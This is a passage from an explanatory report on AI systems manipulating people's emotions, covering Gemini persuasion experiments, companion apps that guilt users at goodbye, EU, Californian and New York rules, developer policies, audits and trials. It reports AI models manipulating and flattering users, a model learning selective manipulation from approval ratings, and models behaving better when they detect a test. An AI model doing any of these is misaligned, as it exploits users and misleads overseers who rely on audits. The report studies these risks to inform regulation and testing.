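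Kowal and colleagues object that the experiment was too small to be very reassuring. The odds of a change in belief roughly doubled on average from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but with very wide margins of error. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is probably the better persuader. They are right that a non-significant difference is not evidence that the models are equally persuasive, but such wide margins are also compatible with no improvement. The nine later experiments were much larger but did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they can't settle which model is more persuasive. Google has since released a new generation of Gemini.

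The threshold is part of Google's rules on misuse, which deal with people who use a model to cause harm. It fits a propaganda campaign better than a companion app that has learned in training to make users feel guilty about leaving. Such an app might affect millions of people slightly without changing anyone's beliefs "substantially".

### Why the risk could grow

These experiments tested brief text conversations with a stranger. Future assistants may interact with the same users for years, speak aloud and adjust to users' moods. The table lists the features that worry people most and the closest evidence from human studies.

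| Feature | How it could help a manipulator | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It reveals what a person fears or regrets | Political and demographic profiles added very little persuasion, but they contained no emotional weaknesses |
| Voice and video | Tone and timing can convey warmth or alarm | Akbulut and colleagues tested only text |
| Long relationships | People trust a companion and dread losing it | Appeals to stay worked on people who had known a chatbot for minutes |
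| Live emotional feedback | The system can keep whatever is working | Pictures evolved on people's fear ratings grew more frightening, but those evolved on skin conductance did not |
| Experiments at scale | A company can find effects too small for researchers to see | Training on clicks made Meta's ads slightly more effective |

Each row is plausible, but the evidence for most of them comes from a different task, and the full combination is untested. King says Google plans to study audio, video, images and models that take actions.

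Large experiments deserve more attention than they usually get, because they don't require a cleverer model. Suppose 12% of people donate after an ordinary conversation. With 1,200 people in each group, about as many as in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, a study has a good chance of detecting an increase in the donation rate only if the increase is nearly 4 percentage points or more. A company with a million users in each group could detect an increase of about 0.13 points. If it found 30 changes that each had this effect, and the effects added up, the donation rate would rise by almost 4 points, even though no single change would look like manipulation.

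The effects might not accumulate. A million votes barely improved the Nightmare Machine, probably because its faces were too similar. A language model can produce far more varied material, so this problem may limit a chatbot less. A model can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, training on approval was enough to teach a model selective manipulation.

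It is less clear that more capable models are inherently more persuasive. *Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report on Google's open model, described a donation test in which people who talked to Gemma 2 or earlier Gemini models gave about as much as people who talked to nobody. Gemini 3 Pro did get more people to invest their bonus, but the tasks were too different to establish a trend. Akbulut and colleagues' donation results were not significant. They also note that Hackenburg and colleagues found factual detail mattered more to persuasion than model size.

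Greater capability more clearly helps a model carry out a plan. A weak model told to befriend someone for six months and then ask for money would forget the plan or contradict itself. A strong model might manage it, and experiments that last nine minutes cannot rule this out.

### What could hold it back

The best-measured reason to doubt that a capable assistant could manipulate people through their emotions is that personalizing arguments makes them only slightly more persuasive. That finding comes from political arguments, and it may not apply to an AI companion that knows a user is terrified of being abandoned.

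People might also get used to emotional appeals. Someone whose assistant sounds alarmed every day will presumably stop being alarmed, as skin conductance responses weaken when people see similar pictures repeatedly. The little evidence from chatbots doesn't yet support this. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional dilemmas, people became slightly more likely to make harmful choices as they went on, though the trend could be due to chance and each person faced only three dilemmas. A manipulator could also vary its approach, which would slow any habituation.

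People may resist manipulation once they notice it, but the evidence is mixed. The weaker response to fear and guilt in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments would fit this, as would the anger that clingy farewells provoked. In Sabour and colleagues' study, however, more people voiced suspicion of the chatbot with psychological strategies, yet it led people to harmful options about as often as the less obvious one. The suspicious participants may have resisted while the strategies worked better on everyone else, or they may have followed the advice anyway. Comparing the choices of people who did and didn't notice would help, although people who notice may differ in other ways.

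Resistance also pushes manipulators to be subtle. For example, the companion apps' promise of "one more thing" kept people longer without putting them off the app.

Competing messages may be the strongest protection against manipulation in ordinary life, and these experiments leave them out almost completely. Participants heard from one chatbot or read one set of cards, then decided on the spot. Akbulut and colleagues told people in the policy experiments not to leave the browser window, so they couldn't look up the invented charities. A real investor can ask a friend, read a newspaper or consult a rival assistant. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security against the theft of highly manipulative models, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

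That defence works better against a propaganda campaign, which many people can see and criticize, than against a private conversation. It also depends on having someone else to ask. The people who confide most in companion chatbots tend to have fewer friends and relatives to turn to, so they may hear the fewest competing messages.

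## What do laws and developers' rules prevent?

Few rules in force in December 2026 prevent AI from exploiting people's emotions. The EU bans manipulative AI only when serious harm is likely, and the companion chatbot laws in California and New York mostly require reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Some developers promise more in writing, but outsiders can check only some of those promises.

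Three cases show where the lines fall:

- A studio uses a generator to make the most frightening horror film it can.
- A companion app answers a goodbye by saying how lonely it will be, so that the user feels guilty and stays.
- A shopping assistant invents a wave of burglaries and frightens a user into buying an alarm.

None of these rules stops the film, because the audience has chosen to be frightened. The table covers the other two cases.

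| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Guilt at goodbye | Frightening sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
| EU consumer law | In force | Possibly unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Unclear, and for minors only | Not its main target |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Probably restricted | Probably banned |
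| California and New York companion laws | In force | Allowed, with reminders | Usually not covered |

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads it. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Someone must sell or use the system in the EU, and three further conditions must all hold:

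1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they otherwise would not have.
3. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

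The condition on technique is broad. One of the Commission's examples is a system that plays background sounds or images to make people anxious. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. A model may learn it from its training data or because it earns good ratings from people, as models did with simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The ban can also apply when people notice the technique but cannot resist it. If the manipulation is "merely incidental", though, a company can stay outside the ban by taking suitable precautions.

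The condition on decisions excludes minor influence and lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to emotion if it is open about its aims and gives accurate information. An assistant that frightens a user with real police figures on local burglaries is probably persuading them, but making up the figures would be deception. Regulators only have to prove that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. They normally consider the likely effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can consider a particular person when a system tailors its messages.

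Most everyday manipulation doesn't meet the condition on harm. The horror film might use images too brief to notice, which the Commission lists as a subliminal technique, but it wouldn't lead anyone to make a harmful decision. Inventing a crime wave to sell someone a €40 alarm probably doesn't cause significant harm either, but inventing one to get a pensioner to hand over their savings does.

The guilt-inducing goodbye is the hardest case. In the farewell experiments, begging people to stay kept them about 26 seconds longer than a kind goodbye did. Someone who says goodbye twice a day would lose about five hours a year, which is annoying but not a serious injury. The Commission considers scale and cumulative effects, but it also requires a significant effect on each individual, so the five million hours lost by a million such users would not be enough.

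Emotional dependence could be enough to bring a companion app under the ban. In the Commission's examples, the ban could cover an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicide. It doesn't cover an app whose humanlike design makes people use it more, without other manipulation or likely serious harm. Deciding which description fits a real app requires long-term evidence that researchers mostly lack.

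Another ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system weakened the person's ability to decide, because the people it protects may already find manipulation hard to resist. Lonely people are the most likely to turn to a chatbot for company, but loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation under this ban. Exploiting it may still break the general ban on manipulation.

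A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

### Rules on reading emotions

The AI Act's limits on recognizing emotions are clearer than its limits on evoking them. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of workers or students from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may therefore use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. Biometric data include faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythms. Software may detect that a person is smiling, but inferring that they are happy counts as emotion recognition.

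Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk", which brings extra duties. In May 2026, EU lawmakers postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026, including duties to tell people when they are talking to a machine or when a system is reading their emotions. A further ban took effect in December 2026, but it covers sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

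The studio in the first case could therefore film a test audience's faces, estimate their fear and use the estimates to improve the film, as long as it told the audience and followed data protection law. The emotion-recognition rules don't cover a companion app that infers sadness from the words a user types, because the meaning of a text is not biometric data. Chatbots are most likely to infer emotion this way, and an app can learn more from a user writing that they are dreading the weekend alone than it could from a camera.

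The Act's preamble also doubts whether emotion recognition works, and the Commission cites Barrett and colleagues' review of facial expressions in support.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act because it doesn't require significant harm. It bans misleading or aggressive commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The €40 alarm is an obvious example. The goodbye may also qualify, because regulators now treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision.

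On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed writing that interpretation into law in the Digital Fairness Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They also welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which might help a person who is grieving or isolated.

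The Act is only a proposal. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would start to apply a year after the law entered into force. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever kind of business runs them. The Commission could add to a list of designs that are always illegal, and could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. It isn't clear whether a chatbot's reply is part of an "interface", so the courts might have to decide whether Article 10 covers replies that make users feel guilty for leaving.

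The rules on addictive design may fit the goodbye better. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another from the autumn are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the binding part of an EU legislative text. A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), said a leaked draft included rules for AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong an interaction. The published proposal would let users turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

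Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users (*The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). The objection seems especially strong for companion apps, since someone attached to a clingy chatbot is unlikely to look for a setting that makes it less clingy. Turning such features off by default would protect these users and still let people who enjoy a dramatic character turn them on.

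The proposal's advertising rules are also narrower than those the Commission preferred in its preparatory work. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive personal data, such as health records. An assistant that had detected a user's fear of burglars could apparently still use it to choose an advertisement, subject to the general rules on manipulation.

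### Children and companion chatbots

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, deals directly with emotional attachment. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), the proposal would require companies whose chatbots are open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways that are "likely to create emotional dependencies". These companies would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but small companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations.

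The rule on memory would remove one source of attachment, but a chatbot that forgets everything might miss a warning sign. If a child mentions suicide one evening, the chatbot should take that into account the next day, so the proposal makes an exception for safety.

Roeingh considers a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves to be a grey area. Each message may be harmless on its own, and the same message may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A company would have to predict when a habit will turn into dependence, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. Roeingh also notes that the proposal doesn't explicitly cover how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, humanlike behaviour it is meant to address.

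### California, New York and the courts

American rules on companion chatbots come mainly from the states. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break and remind the user that it is not human at least every three hours. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure for users who talk about suicide. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, users must also be told that the chatbot is not human.

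Neither law bans chatbots from making users feel guilty for leaving. An app could remind the user that it is a machine, then beg them to stay in the next message. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators dropped that part. SB 243 also doesn't cover most sales assistants, because it excludes chatbots used only for customer service. The burglary story would instead come under general laws against deceiving customers.

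SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue the company themselves, without waiting for a regulator to act (Mills, 2026). *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) also mentions a new law in Connecticut and lists three kinds of pressure on companion apps within 14 months: settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million privacy fine for Replika in Italy, and a 67-page complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission.

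Complaints and settlements indicate legal risk, but they establish little about whether emotional design is lawful. A complaint is a request for a regulator to act, and a settlement ends a case before a court decides who was right. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death go ahead. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A constitutional right to produce such output would make any ban on manipulative replies much harder to defend.

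### Does it help to tell people it's a machine?

Disclosure is the most common requirement in these laws, but critics doubt that it has much effect. People who use companion apps generally know that they are talking to software. News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* asks whether the EU's notice will get anyone to stop chatting. In the farewell experiments, people stayed to reassure the companion chatbot they had been talking to, which suggests that people can feel bound by good manners even when they know they are talking to software.

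Reminders that a chatbot is an AI could still help. Some users don't know or forget, especially children and people in distress. A reminder every three hours also interrupts a long session, which may help someone stop even if it tells them nothing new. Readers felt less empathy for stories once they knew ChatGPT had written them, but those readers learned something from the label, so the result is weak evidence about people who already know they're talking to an AI. A fair test would randomly give regular users a reminder, an equally long interruption about something else, or neither, and compare how long they stay and how they feel a week later.

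A more useful notice might disclose the system's objectives. People in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were not told that the chatbot had instructions to promote a particular option. The Commission treats openness about a system's objectives as part of lawful persuasion. The user in the third case would learn much more from "this assistant earns a commission on alarms" than from "this assistant is an AI". It is unknown whether people would act on that information.

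### What developers promise

Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, forbids Claude to manipulate users against their own interests, such as by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. A business that uses Claude in its product cannot override this rule. The constitution permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, and it says Claude should not encourage people to rely on it more than is good for them. Both the guilty goodbye and the invented burglaries would break these rules, but writing a frightening film would not.

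Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, a model should not use psychological manipulation or other means to steer users toward its own agenda. The spec also discourages flattery, and a version from late 2025 added that models should support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. Anthropic's position is similar but more explicit about businesses that want their chatbots to manipulate customers.

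Google's capability threshold for manipulation concerns severe harm, so neither case would come close to meeting it. Among companion apps, Character.AI made one of the clearest changes in late 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This removes the risk for minors the company can identify, but adults can still get guilt-inducing messages when they say goodbye.

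Anyone with access to a model can check some of these promises. A tester could instruct it to play a needy companion, say goodbye several hundred times and count the replies that use guilt. They could also tell it to sell alarms to nervous customers and check whether its claims about crime are true. These tests wouldn't show how the model behaves in a product whose instructions are secret.

Promises about training are harder to verify, because only the developer has the records. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. The maker of a companion app can also avoid a strict developer's rules by building on an open model.

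### Keeping engagement out of training

The most direct safeguard is not to reward a model for keeping people talking. Chai's experiment is decent evidence that such a reward lengthens conversations, so dropping it should remove the pressure to prolong them.

It won't remove every cause. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate people from approval ratings alone, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warm became more sycophantic even though their training used no reward. Filtering the training data isn't a complete fix either, as the booking task showed.

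A better reward might be what users say they want on reflection, which made a Twitter feed less angry. A companion app could ask users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed. Strongly attached users might still say yes, so the company would also need to look at their sleep, work and friendships.

### Auditing goodbyes and moments of distress

Auditors can find manipulation without access to the training records. De Freitas and colleagues found large differences between companion apps using only 200 simulated farewells per app. A regulator could cheaply repeat this test after every update, and could also simulate users who say they are frightened, grieving or short of money.

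An audit can miss rare manipulation. If an app manipulated people in 1.5% of farewells, an audit of 200 farewells would still find no cases about 5% of the time, because 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 farewells.

The choice of simulated user matters even more, and auditors need to simulate the users a company would least like them to test. Suppose an app begs 60% of its emotionally dependent users to stay, and nobody else. If such users make up 2% of the total, the overall rate is only 1.2%. An audit with 200 contented simulated users would find no cases, while one with 50 dependent users would find about 30.

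A model may also behave better when it detects a test. The Commission gives this as an example of a deceptive technique that the AI Act may ban if it is likely to cause serious harm. Checking a sample of real conversations would help, but these are some of the most private records a company holds. An independent auditor could run a classifier on the company's own computers and publish only how often it flags a problem. Someone would still have to make the company fix any problems the audit found.

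### Testing on people before release

Companies already test new models on users, but often to find out which version they prefer. Such testing didn't stop the GPT-4o update, which the users who tried it seemed to like. The choice of measure also matters, since Chai's best reward model for producing long conversations was not its best for bringing users back.

A better trial would randomly assign people to the old or new model for several weeks. It would measure how often they stayed after saying they wanted to leave, what they felt, what they bought and whether they later regretted it. For a shopping assistant, the company could compare refund requests and check whether customers still believed anything false about the danger.

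A trial of ordinary size would still miss small effects. A company can detect smaller effects after release by keeping a random share of users on the old model and comparing the two groups for months. It should ask for the users' consent, given the reaction to Facebook's emotional contagion experiment.

Trials before release also tend to exclude the people most at risk, as Sabour and colleagues' study did. Excluding them is right for an experiment, but they will be able to use the product, so a company also has to monitor for harm after release. The KIDS Act would require this monitoring for chatbots open to minors, but it exempts micro and small enterprises, and a company with few employees can still have many users.
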